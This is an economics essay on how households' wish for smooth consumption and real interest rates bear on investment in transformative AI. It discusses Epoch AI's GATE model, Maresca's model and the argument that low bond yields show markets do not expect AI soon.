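Extinction risk works the same way because it adds to ρ. A yearly risk of one percentage point reduces growth by 1/θ points but leaves the real rate at 30%. With θ at 1, growth falls from 28% to 27% and the share of output invested falls from 95% to 92.5%. Even a yearly risk of ten points, which would make extinction almost certain within a few decades, would leave growth at 18% and investment at 70% of output.

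These investment shares are far above any on record. Total US investment, including houses and durable consumer goods, has averaged about 25% of GDP since the 1950s, according to the Chicago Fed study. With A at 0.40 and depreciation at 10%, an economy that invested 25% of its output would only replace the capital that wears out and wouldn't grow. The model also assumes that companies can install any amount of capital at once and that nothing else, such as land or energy, becomes scarce.

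A can change over time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and automation grow along with the economy, and growth itself accelerates. If the saving rate stays above some positive minimum, output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper argues that households in a standard growth model would keep their saving rate above that minimum, so consumption smoothing in such a model can delay the explosion but not prevent it.

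### When a higher return raises saving

A higher return gives households a reason to save more, because each dollar they put aside will buy more later. It also gives them a reason to save less, because they need fewer dollars to reach any particular standard of living in the future. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, derive a rule that combines the two effects. Each year a household consumes the following fraction of its wealth:

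r − (r − ρ)/θ

If θ is 1 and ρ is 2%, the two effects cancel, and a household that lives entirely off its investments consumes 2% of its wealth whatever the return. If θ is 2, a higher return makes it spend more from the start: 6% of its wealth when the return is 10% and 16% when the return is 30%. Its wealth still grows faster at the higher return, by 14% a year instead of 4%. If θ is 0.8, a higher return makes it spend less: 1.75% of its wealth when the return is 3% and 1.25% when the return is 5%. At a return of 10%, the formula gives zero, so the household would postpone consumption forever and the model has no sensible solution.

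The result is different for people who live on wages, as most do, because wealth in the rule includes the present value of future wages, which falls when the interest rate rises. Somebody who earns $60,000 a year indefinitely and has no other assets has wealth of $2 million at a rate of 3% and $1.5 million at 4%. With θ at 2, raising the rate from 3% to 4% cuts this person's consumption from $50,000 to $45,000 a year, so their saving rises by half, from $10,000 to $15,000. The saving schedule can therefore slope upward even if people care a lot about smoothing their consumption.

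Now suppose the rate stays at 3%, but this person begins to expect their wage to grow by 1% a year. The present value of their wages rises to $3 million, and they want to consume $75,000, which is more than they earn. Because they expect growth, they want to save less at any given interest rate, and it would take a higher rate to make them save again.

### Before and after AI arrives

This difference between returns and wages helps explain why the brake may be strongest before transformative AI exists. Once it exists, people can earn a very high return by investing in it. Before that, capital earns an ordinary return, and households may expect to become rich whether or not they save.

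Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses a growth model with θ set to 1 to analyze the periods before and after AI arrives. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year before AI arrives and by 30% a year afterwards. Households don't know when AI will arrive, but they assign a probability to each year based on published forecasts. Maresca uses two sets of probabilities, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus.

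In the version where everyone keeps their share of labour income, the prospect of AI leads households to consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, which runs down its capital. The one-year real rate starts at about 3.1% and the 30-year rate at 5.7% or 7.2%, depending on the forecast. When AI arrives, rates quickly move to about 35%.

A real economy couldn't do all of this, because existing capital, such as a power station, can't be turned into consumer goods. The most people can do is stop replacing old capital as it wears out. If they wanted to consume more than that allows, interest rates would have to rise further to stop them.

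The fall in saving also depends on whether the gains from growth come as labour income or as returns on capital. In Maresca's model, productivity growth raises labour income even for a household that has saved nothing. If all the gains came as returns on capital, households with θ at 1 would keep consuming the same fraction of their wealth, so the prospect of AI would not reduce their saving. With θ at 2, they would consume more before the gains arrived. The expectation of AI therefore restrains investment beforehand if people think they will share in the growth without owning capital, or if they prefer smooth consumption strongly enough.

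At the other extreme, Maresca's main scenario has AI take over all human labour, with each household receiving a share of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth on the day AI arrives. Households therefore save to get ahead of one another, and the saving rate starts at about 80% of output. The one-year interest rate also rises, to 10% or 16%, because lending money in the bond market means giving up capital that carries a claim on future AI labour. The saving lowers the ordinary return on capital, so high interest rates and heavy investment occur together. Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. But his result suggests that a high bond rate should not be treated as the cost of capital when owning capital brings advantages that bonds do not.

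The arrival date of AI in this model doesn't depend on investment, so low saving can't delay it. Epoch AI's GATE model does include the effect of investment on when AI arrives.

Rates stay high after AI arrives only if people expect growth to stay high. Cook thinks the neutral rate might already be higher because of strong investment, and could come down again once the productivity gains are more fully realised. Her view differs from Maresca's result mainly because she has a more limited change in mind. If AI makes the economy 20% more productive and growth then returns to normal, households expect no further acceleration and companies have finished most of their building. Musalem adds that if people expect a productivity gain to fade, the natural rate falls, since they save some of their temporarily high income.

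### When the supply of capital responds only partly to its return

In the standard model with a representative household, companies' demand for capital cannot raise the interest rate permanently unless it also raises long-run growth. As long as the rate exceeds ρ + θg, the household adds capital faster than the economy grows, which pushes the return back down. In the long run, the household will supply any amount of capital at a rate of ρ + θg. In this model, AI could therefore crowd out other investment only temporarily.

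Moll and colleagues think that this is an extreme assumption. In *Uneven Growth*, each household runs a constant risk of losing all its wealth and having to start again with only its wages. This stands for several things that happen to real fortunes: owners die without passing them on, heirs spend them, and businesses fail. Somebody always has to rebuild the lost capital out of saving, and people will only do this fast enough if the return is high. If p is the yearly chance of losing everything, the long-run return is:

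r = ρ + θg + pθ × (capital's share of income)

The share is net of depreciation and of the investment needed to keep up with growth. As automation raises the share, the economy needs more capital relative to wages, and households demand a higher return to supply that capital.

The paper tests this with US automation between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share of income before depreciation rose from 34.5% to 43%. With a representative household, this automation would eventually raise capital relative to output by about 25%. In the paper's model, it rises by only 15%, and the return to wealth rises permanently from 6.5% to 7.2%. Two fifths of the extra capital is never built, even though households in the model supply roughly 50% more capital for each additional percentage point of return. Output rises by 11%, but average wages end up about 1% lower because capital owners receive more of the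 gains.

AI could raise capital's share much further. Suppose the chance of losing everything is 4% a year, θ is 2, and AI raises capital's net share of income from 20% to 80%. The formula then adds 4.8 percentage points to the return, even if growth does not change. This higher return would be a lasting restraint on compute and every other kind of capital, even if no one expected to become rich. Total capital would still increase, but by less than it would if saving responded more to the return.

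The model also suggests that the interest rate on safe bonds may be a poor measure of what AI companies pay for funds. In an extended version, only some households can invest in risky business capital, and they want compensation for the risk. Automation increases the amount of risky capital these households have to hold, which widens the gap between the return on capital and the safe rate. The safe rate may rise or fall. The estimated safe rate in the United States fell by about three percentage points between 1960 and 2020. The return on business capital rose by one to two points between 1970 and 2020, by the measures Moll and colleagues use. A company that sells shares to finance data centres has to offer investors something closer to the return on business capital.

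## Consumption smoothing in Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) models a world economy in which higher investment in AI automates people's work sooner. People's wish to consume today can therefore delay the boom itself, which it couldn't do in Maresca's model. The researchers built the model at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and put it online so that anyone can change its settings.

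### From investment to output and back

The economy in GATE can invest in chips and data centres, research on better chips, and research on better software. Better chips help only with new purchases, while better software also gets more out of every chip already running. Together these investments determine the supply of effective compute, the number of calculations available after adjusting for software improvements.

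Some of this compute goes into training, and larger training runs let AI do more tasks. In the model's default settings, AI can already do 10% of all tasks, and the largest training run so far has used 5 × 10^25 calculations. AI can do more tasks once a training run exceeds about 4 × 10^30 calculations, and all tasks at about 3 × 10^36. Between those sizes, each tenfold increase lets AI do roughly another 15% of all tasks. The 3 × 10^36 figure comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Erdil and colleagues call it highly uncertain. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", which can replace people one for one in any task that AI can do.

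Tasks in GATE complement one another, so the ones that still need people limit total output. At the default settings, unlimited digital workers in 30% of tasks could raise output by at most 80%, if all human workers moved to the remaining tasks and ordinary capital stayed the same. Output could triple with 50% of tasks automated, and rise about 45-fold with 90%. Automating the last tasks therefore adds far more output than automating the first, which is a reason to invest long before AI produces much.

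Output then goes to five uses: consumption, computing hardware, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. As output grows, there is more to invest, which leads to more compute and more automation.

### The planner and its preferences

An imaginary social planner makes every decision on behalf of a representative household. The planner divides output among the five uses and compute between training and running models, so as to maximise the following sum of well-being over time:

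∫ e^(−(ρ − n)t) × (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ) dt

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth, which is 0.25% a year by default. Time preference, ρ, is 5% by default, and users can set it from 3% to 7%. Smoothing strength, θ, is 1.45 by default, with a range of 1 to 6. (The paper calls these β and η, and uses ρ and θ for unrelated quantities.)

Both defaults are debatable. Erdil and colleagues take ρ from the discount rates that governments use to evaluate public projects. But those rates apply to consumption, so they normally include an allowance for people being richer later, which the model already accounts for through θ. If the right discount rate for consumption is 5%, growth is 2% and θ is 1.45, only about 2% is left for time preference. The default household is probably too impatient, and a more patient one would want to invest even more.

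The default θ, on the other hand, may be too low, which would make the household too willing to give up consumption now in order to invest. The paper bases it on an average elasticity of intertemporal substitution of about 0.6 in studies of the United States, which it adjusts upwards because richer people seem to have higher elasticities. Havranek's estimates for asset owners imply a higher θ of roughly 2.5 to 3.3.

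In the basic version, the planner knows the whole future, including how much compute each task requires and how much progress research will bring. The model optimizes the plan over about 160 years and reports the first 80. The planner's objective doesn't include a risk of extinction, although a user could imitate a constant yearly risk by raising ρ.

In GATE, the household prefers smooth consumption because an extra dollar is worth c^(−θ) to it, which falls as consumption per person, c, rises. The planner invests until the return on another dollar falls to ρ + θg, the rate in the Ramsey rule, where ρ is the household's discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. With the default settings, this required return is about 8% when consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 34% when it grows by 20%.

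GATE has no interest rates, and Erdil and colleagues list this among its limitations. They say a version with markets would let researchers study interest rates and test the model against them.

### Smoothing and the cost of building quickly

Besides the household's preferences, the planner has another reason to spread investment over many years. Building quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. GATE represents this with adjustment costs, which rise with the amount of capital added in a year relative to the existing stock. The table gives the average cost of new capital at the default settings, compared with its price without bottlenecks.

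| Capital added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost of ordinary capital | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 200% | 2 times | 39 times |

Doubling the stock of compute in one year costs more than five times as much as increasing it by 50%, so even a planner with no wish to smooth consumption would avoid doubling it that quickly if it could wait. A planner who could install any number of chips at their normal price would still hesitate to make the household live on very little for a year.

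Another difference is that adjustment costs apply to compute and ordinary capital separately, while smoothing applies only to household consumption. If the planner spends $1 trillion more on chips and $1 trillion less on office buildings, consumption does not change this year, so smoothing does not discourage the shift, but the adjustment cost of compute still rises.

### The default run

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), the March post that introduced the model, reports that the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a defence of the model published in June by two of its creators, gives $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of output. Actual spending on compute in 2024 was $200 billion by the model's own estimate. The nearly $1 trillion that Horwich cites for data-centre investment in 2027 would be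 about 4% of the $25 trillion the planner spends in 2025.

World output in this run grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. It also depends on the world having invested $25 trillion in 2025, which did not happen.

Erdil and colleagues show consumption only in a chart, but the model's starting values suggest that it need not fall much at first. The economy begins with $450 trillion of ordinary capital, of which 6.5% wears out each year. Replacing that takes $29 trillion a year, about as much as the world normally saves. If the planner diverted $25 trillion of this saving to AI and kept consumption unchanged, ordinary capital would shrink by 5% to 6% in the first year, which would lower output by about 2%. If AI had still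 added nothing after five years, output would be about 9% lower.

Epoch AI reports a large shift from conventional capital to compute. So in GATE, much of the smoothing probably comes from the planner not replacing houses, factories and roads, much as AI projects displaced other investment in the earlier example with saving and investment schedules. The 24% therefore doesn't measure how far the household cuts its consumption.

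The $25 trillion would also buy fewer chips than one might expect, because at the adjustment costs in the table, much of any spending on that scale would pay for building quickly.

### Why the planner still invests so much

Potlogea and Ho explain the result by how much money AI could earn. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that if it could do every task. Getting this income sooner could justify huge spending.

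Suppose, as a simplified example, that consumption stays at its present level until AI makes everyone ten times richer. By consuming less this year only, the household can bring that change forward by one year, which gives it an extra year of higher consumption ten years from now. The table shows the largest cut in this year's consumption that the household would accept in exchange.

| Smoothing strength | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 7% |
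|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| θ = 1.45 | 58% | 52% | 46% |
| θ = 2 | 40% | 35% | 31% |
| θ = 3 | 24% | 21% | 18% |
| θ = 6 | 10% | 9% | 8% |

At the default settings, the household would give up half of a year's consumption if AI made everyone ten times richer, and only 61% if AI made everyone a hundred times richer. Smoothing restrains the household, but only weakly compared with the gain. Within the ranges that GATE allows, θ matters far more than ρ.

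The default θ is close to 1, which helps explain why fast growth does so little to discourage investment. If an AI system always earns the same share of world output, faster growth raises its future earnings but also makes the household discount them more heavily. On net, the household discounts the system's share of output at a rate of ρ + (θ − 1)g.

If θ is 1, the effects cancel, and with ρ at 5% the system is worth 20 times its current yearly earnings however fast the economy grows. At the default θ of 1.45, it is worth 17 times its earnings when growth is 2% and 7 times when growth is 20%. With θ at 3, the same rise in growth would cut its value from 11 times its earnings to about 2. A planner with Havranek's θ would have much less reason to buy a system that earns most of its money in a boom.

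The strength of consumption smoothing, θ, has a more direct effect once AI can do everything. Capital, including compute, is then the only input the economy needs, and the growth formula from the previous section applies. If capital returns 30% after depreciation and ρ is 5%, the economy grows 25% a year with θ at 1, 17% with θ at the default of 1.45 and only 4% with θ at 6. Raising ρ from 3% to 7% at the default θ would lower growth from about 19% to 16%.

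Erdil and colleagues say that changing either parameter alters how aggressively the planner invests in AI research, but they give no figures. Measuring the effect requires running the full model with different preferences, which users can do themselves with some caution. When θ is high, the household gets close to its maximum well-being at fairly modest levels of consumption, so it is hard for the program to distinguish a good plan from a slightly better one. Values of θ very close to 1 can also cause numerical problems. Epoch AI's documentation for the online version recommends changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result persists.

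### The gap between the model and actual investment

If the planner is right, investors are missing an enormous opportunity. Potlogea and Ho tested two possible explanations with optional additions to the model.

Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, because others copy it. To represent this, the planner in one test of GATE acts as if research were a tenth as productive as it is. Initial investment barely changes, perhaps because the adjustment affects only research and the planner can still buy as many chips as before.

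The other addition is uncertainty: the planner now thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. It can't find out early which case is true, because the two look identical until AI reaches that point. With both additions, initial investment in AI falls from 24% of output to about 15%. Smoothing strength matters here too, because θ also measures the household's dislike of risk. If automation stops at 30%, the household gets a much smaller reward for the consumption it gave up.

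Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with both additions and with workers unable to change tasks. In that run, world output still grew 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks, and more than 30% a year around the point where it could do all of them.

Epoch AI admits it does not know why actual investment is so much lower than in the model. Its possible explanations are future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the cost of robots, and investors' tendency to follow one another or to assume that life will go on as usual. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, Epoch AI takes the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm AI might do.

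A stronger preference for smooth consumption is not on their list, and it would not be enough on its own. Even with θ at 6, the household in the example above would give up 9% of a year's consumption, which is many times what the world spends on AI. If people expected growth like that in the default run and held back because they wanted smooth consumption, they would also demand real interest rates of 30% or more, and nobody was paying such rates for safe loans in 2025. It is much more likely that investors don't expect the growth that the model's planner foresees.

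### Objections to the single household

In a review that Epoch AI published, economist Ben Golub calls the model an impressive achievement and accepts the planner as a reasonable starting point. He points out that, apart from research spillovers, a planner and a market would reach the same result if people could trade and insure against everything. In that case, ρ + θg would also be the market interest rate.

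Golub objects that the model leaves out taxes and subsidies, which make the return investors receive differ from the return on the project. Suppose the household requires a return of 34%. An AI project that earns 50% would go ahead in GATE, but with a 40% tax on the return, investors would get only 30% and turn it down. Golub thinks taxes and subsidies would be easy to add and could have large effects on the timing of AI. He also asks for a better explanation of the adjustment costs. This matters here because a modeller who gets them wrong will misjudge how much of the delay comes from preferences.

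Seth Benzell criticizes GATE's representative household more harshly. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode with fellow economist Andrey Fradkin, he argues that no single agent plans the world's saving. Countries disagree about where investment should happen, people save according to their age, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. AI would also move income from workers to the owners of capital, so total saving would depend on whether those owners are more or less inclined to spend than workers. The representative household can't capture this shift because it receives all the income either way.

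Benzell agrees that the prospect of a richer future should reduce saving, as it does in GATE. But he suspects, without offering an estimate, that the model understates the effect and that the fall in saving could severely reduce the economy's ability to reinvest in chips and machines. If Havranek's values for θ are right, Benzell's suspicion is reasonable, at least for a household whose income will rise whether or not it saves.

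Fradkin also considers the representative-agent approach inadequate, but it bothers him less. He notes that nearly all of Jones's papers on AI use it and that both hosts found those papers very useful. Both hosts put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, mainly because they doubt that the economy could reorganise so quickly, but also because of their doubts about saving.

### Fixing investment by assumption

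Benzell proposes dropping the household's preferences and letting users choose the saving rate. He thinks the household's only real function in GATE is to determine how much the economy saves, and that it does so confusingly. Users who think AI will make people save less could enter a lower rate and see the effect.

Epoch AI's older Direct Approach model, which forecasts AI progress from trends in compute, takes investment as an input. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares the model's inputs with the views of experts and successful forecasters, who expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI did. Such comparisons are easy when each assumption is a separate number. But consumption smoothing cannot slow investment in this kind of model, because spending follows the assumed path regardless of how rich people expect to become.

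In the simple economy from the previous section, raising θ from 2 to 4 cut growth from 14% to 7% a year because households chose to save less. If the model had instead fixed saving at 60% of output, growth would have stayed at 14% regardless of θ.

A model with a fixed saving rate can therefore produce a boom that households would not choose to fund. Households with θ at 4 would require a return of 58% to accept consumption growth of 14% a year, but capital in this economy returns only 30%. They would rather consume more now, and would save enough to fund the boom only if forced to.

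## The argument that low real rates mean markets do not expect transformative AI

Real interest rates in 2025 were far too low for investors to have shared the forecast of GATE's planner. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay Chow and colleagues published on 10 January 2023, made the same kind of argument two years before GATE appeared. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

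Their argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI would bring either very fast growth or human extinction.
2. If people expect either one, long-term real interest rates rise.
3. Bond markets absorb such expectations, because traders who notice something the price has missed can make money from it.
4. Long-term real rates are low.

Therefore, either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or bond markets are badly wrong. The three economists thought the first more likely. They called this the best "outside view" evidence on when AI will arrive, meaning evidence that needs no detailed forecast of the technology. But they told readers to treat it as one model among several. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew the same inference from interest rates in an appendix a few months later.

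The second premise is the Ramsey rule with extinction risk added. The first premise is less secure than it looks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts of those effects differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. Bond buyers might likewise expect AGI by 2035 and growth of only 3% afterwards. Low rates would then reflect their growth forecast, and we could not infer from them when bond buyers expect AGI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, which matters if AI mainly brings goods that do not exist yet.

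### The yields and the calculation

The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, but it averaged 0.7% over the year and was below zero as late as March. The 10-year rate also ended the year at 1.6%, after being below −1% in March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-indexed bond at −2.4%. A buyer who held that bond to maturity would lose about 70% of the purchasing power they invested. It would be an odd purchase for someone who expected to be either very rich or dead well before 2071.

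Chow and colleagues estimated what rates should have been by converting Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive into yearly probabilities of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that AI, if it arrives, has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never arrives.

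They then varied when AI arrives in their model. The table compares the rise in the model's 30-year rate with the ceiling, −ln(1−p)/30, which is the most that a probability p of AI within thirty years can add to a 30-year yield. The ceilings in the table use annual compounding, as the model does.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Implied chance within 30 years | Ceiling on the rise | Rise in their model |
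|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 15.3 points | 13.0 points |

In every row, the model produces most of the rate increase that the ceiling allows, so its results depend almost entirely on the chance that AI arrives before the bond matures. This makes the calculation hard to dispute on its details. When the economists added a 20% chance that economic growth stops by 2053, which makes people save more, Cotra's probabilities still raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points.

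### How much a low yield can rule out

To infer the probability of transformative AI from a yield, we need to know what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody knows. The model's estimate of 2.8% was 1.2 percentage points too high even for the end of 2022. A 30% chance of transformative AI within thirty years would move the rate by about the same amount, so factors the model leaves out could easily mask that effect.

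Real rates also move a lot for reasons other than AI. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought, probably rightly, that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. The chance of transformative AI would have to be at least 45% to raise the rate that much, so if other factors caused the 2022 rise, an observer should not expect to detect a smaller chance from the level of the rate.

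Low rates are stronger evidence against high probabilities of transformative AI. If investors had held Cotra's views at the start of 2022, when the 30-year rate was −0.4%, the rate without AI would have had to be about −3.5%. Shorter bonds give a stronger test of the shortest timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add up to 6.9 percentage points to a 10-year yield if AI brought extinction. With the essay's mix of mostly growth and some extinction, it would add four to five points, because a boom that begins in year eight has little time to raise incomes before the bond matures. The actual yield was 1.6%, so it is very hard to believe that bond buyers expected anything like this. They could well have believed in a 10% chance within ten years, which would add less than a point.

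The essay's claim that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years holds up if it means that investors did not think such timelines likely. The essay's title made the stronger claim that markets were not expecting AI in the next 30 years. But the yields of 2022 fit a 5% chance of AI over thirty years about as well as a 25% chance, because the yields implied by those two probabilities differ by only 0.8 percentage points.

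### How the claim has changed

In November 2023 the three economists turned the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Chow and colleagues defined transformative AI as technology that causes either 30% growth or extinction, which made their first premise true by definition. This closes a gap in the argument, but it also means that low rates are evidence only against AI with those effects. They extended the theory to people who are short-sighted or follow rules of thumb, and added evidence from surveys and patents that expected growth raises real rates. The paper ends by recommending that forecasters monitor real rates, a weaker conclusion than the one in the essay's title.

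The December 2024 version is titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and the latest version, from June 2026, keeps that title. The 2024 abstract puts more weight on the evidence that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. The paper has claimed since 2023 that long-term real rates would rise whether AI brings rapid growth or threatens humanity, and Christensen and Rudebusch cite the 2026 version for this view.

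Halperin's view of how much can be inferred from the rates has changed more. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he described the argument as a gut check on growth of 30%, or at least above 10%, within a short time. The 30-year real rate had by then reached 2.75%, which he considered high for recent decades but within historical norms. He said that markets do not expect such growth in the next five or ten years, "maybe even the next 20 years", and that he finds it quite possible later on. The essay had used a horizon of 30 to 50 years.

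He added that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates, and the arithmetic supports him. With θ at 1, a 20% chance that growth will rise from 2% to 5% in year 15 adds about a quarter of a percentage point to a 30-year yield, and real rates can move that much in a few weeks.

Halperin attributes most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to the fight against inflation, much as the essay explained the rise of 2022. Both explanations are reasonable, but it is risky to treat low rates as evidence about AI while attributing every rise to something else. Anyone who uses real rates as a warning sign should decide beforehand how large a rise would change their mind.

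### Why bonds and not shares

The soaring share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret as a forecast of AI than real interest rates are, because a boom would raise share prices but extinction would make shares worthless. An investor who thinks the two equally likely might pay the same price for a share as someone who expects neither. Expecting either outcome raises real rates, so low rates are evidence that investors expect neither.

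Even a boom without any danger might not raise share prices. It would increase future profits but also raise the rate at which investors discount them, and Chow and colleagues point out that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution determines which effect is larger. If θ is above 1, an asset that always earns the same share of output loses value when growth speeds up, as the earlier calculation for GATE showed. The effect also differs between the companies in a stock index. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, AGI would make assets that complement it more valuable and assets that compete with it less valuable.

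Growth, extinction risk and companies' demand for funds all push real rates up, so we could not tell from a high rate which of them investors had in mind. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion issued by Meta and says that borrowing for data centres is probably raising rates already. Low rates are therefore better evidence against transformative AI than high rates would be for it.

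### Whether bond markets would know

Prices can be wrong under the efficient market hypothesis. Chow and colleagues say that the current price almost certainly is wrong, but that nobody can tell in which direction. They acknowledge that this is hard to test, because a test needs a theory of what the price should be. For example, if AI transformed the economy in 2035 and real rates had stayed low until 2034, we would not know whether traders had failed to foresee it or whether expected growth affects rates less than the Ramsey rule implies.

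They offer two examples of what traders can find out. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. When the United States tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from a 461% jump in the share price of lithium producers that the bombs contained lithium. But in both cases somebody already knew the answer or could find it by investigation, and traders were rewarded quickly. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a trader who guesses right might wait twenty years to be paid. They list tests of long-range market forecasts as work that still needs doing.

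Readers of the essay by Chow and colleagues argued about whether Covid showed that markets are slow to anticipate large shocks. One pointed out that the Dow Jones began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after that reader had started stocking up for a lockdown. Another replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China reported ten or more new cases, so traders may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. I find the second account more convincing, but if traders wait for visible evidence, they may also react late to a technology whose largest economic effects might come suddenly.

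The internet boom of the 1990s is a closer parallel. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that the ten-year productivity forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters stayed steady from 1992 through 1998. Productivity data are published late, are heavily revised and miss much of what companies spend on reorganising around a new technology. Traders may have done better because, unlike the forecasters, they had money at stake, but they were working from the same data.

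A more basic objection is that prices can only reflect what traders have considered. One reader of the essay doubted that anybody at a trading firm had a probability of transformative AI in a spreadsheet, or that those who did controlled enough money to affect prices. Another replied that ignoring an important probability is a mistake that rivals have every incentive to exploit. That is a good answer when traders can profit quickly, but a third reader noted that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people follow the AI debate, doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. A trader there who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

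By 2026, traders had almost certainly heard the idea. Share prices fell that February after the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo, dated June 2028, about an economy wrecked by AI, although the memo may not have caused the fall. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the episode shows how far ahead markets look. It could also mean that many traders had not considered the scenario until Citrini published it.

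### Betting on short timelines

If markets are wrong, someone who expects transformative AI soon can profit. Chow and colleagues first suggest shorting long-term government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later, at a lower price if rates have risen. They estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in US Treasury bonds alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, whose value falls by roughly 4% for each percentage point that rates rise. A rise of three percentage points would cost the holders about $2 trillion, with slightly more than half of that loss on bonds maturing in over ten years.

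Long bonds react much more strongly. A fund holding long-dated TIPS, with a sensitivity of 20% per point, would lose 60% if rates rose by three points. According to the essay, this rule of thumb exaggerates large moves; the true loss would be closer to 45%. A fund that borrows to bet against long bonds, with a position three times its investors' stake, would gain about 162% from the same rise by the same rule, but it would lose more than half of its investors' money if rates fell by one point.

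All of this assumes that the market comes to accept Cotra's probabilities. The potential gain is much smaller for an investor with a more moderate estimate. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of explosive growth reduced the price of a 30-year bond from $40.66 to $32.65. An investor who shorted this bond and then persuaded the rest of the market would gain about 20%, and the persuading might take a decade. A two-percentage-point move in rates like that of 2022, which had little to do with AI, changes the price of such a bond by about 45%. A sensible fund manager could believe in the 20% chance and still not make the trade. The pressure that is supposed to correct bond prices is therefore weakest for moderate probabilities, which are also the hardest to detect in yields.

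Readers raised further problems with waiting. If 3% of investors come to believe in AGI six years before it arrives, large institutions may trade against them and keep the price from moving. An early believer who expects this, or who suspects that no more investors will be persuaded, has no reason to enter the market. Any profit may also come late. One reader of the essay imagined ending up with more than $10 million and three years of normal life left to spend it in.

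Chow and colleagues agree that the bet is risky, since rates could fall first and force an investor to close the position at a loss. They find the worry that the market will never correct less convincing, because anyone who refuses the bet for that reason must believe both that AI will go from harmless to lethal practically overnight and that traders will notice nothing beforehand. They mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

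This reply works better for extinction than for growth. If traders change their minds only once the boom has visibly begun, a believer with θ = 1 who is ten times richer by then gets a tenth as much benefit from each dollar of profit as they would have at the start. The trade is therefore most valuable if traders change their minds years before AI changes the economy. The price of long-dated TIPS fell by about a fifth between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so an investor who shorted them would have made a decent profit before the cost of holding the position. If Halperin is right about the causes, that fall had little to do with AI.

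The second trade is to borrow, which doesn't require anybody else to change their mind because the borrower gains from having the money early. The essay recommends it especially to philanthropists, who could take out long loans at low rates and spend the money at once on causes such as AI safety research. Someone with a ρ of 1% who expects a flat income and sees a 3% chance of extinction each year should be willing to borrow at any real rate below about 4%. At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for thirty years at 1.6%. Few people or charities can get close to that rate, and their lenders usually want collateral or earlier repayment, so many believers who would like to borrow at the market rate cannot.

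### Whether people facing extinction would spend more

Some readers did not believe that people who fear the end of the world would borrow to enjoy themselves. They compared the situation to a card game in which a player who is losing badly should assume the right card will come, because otherwise their choices make no difference. On this view, a person who sees a 90% chance of extinction should plan for the other 10%, and would be foolish to enter that future in debt.

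The comparison leaves out the fact that people enjoy what they consume this year whether or not there is a next year, while a card player gets nothing for the hands before the last one. The Euler equation already accounts for the 10%, since knowing that they will have to repay if they survive limits how much people borrow. The real rate can also rise without anyone borrowing, if people put less into their pension funds.

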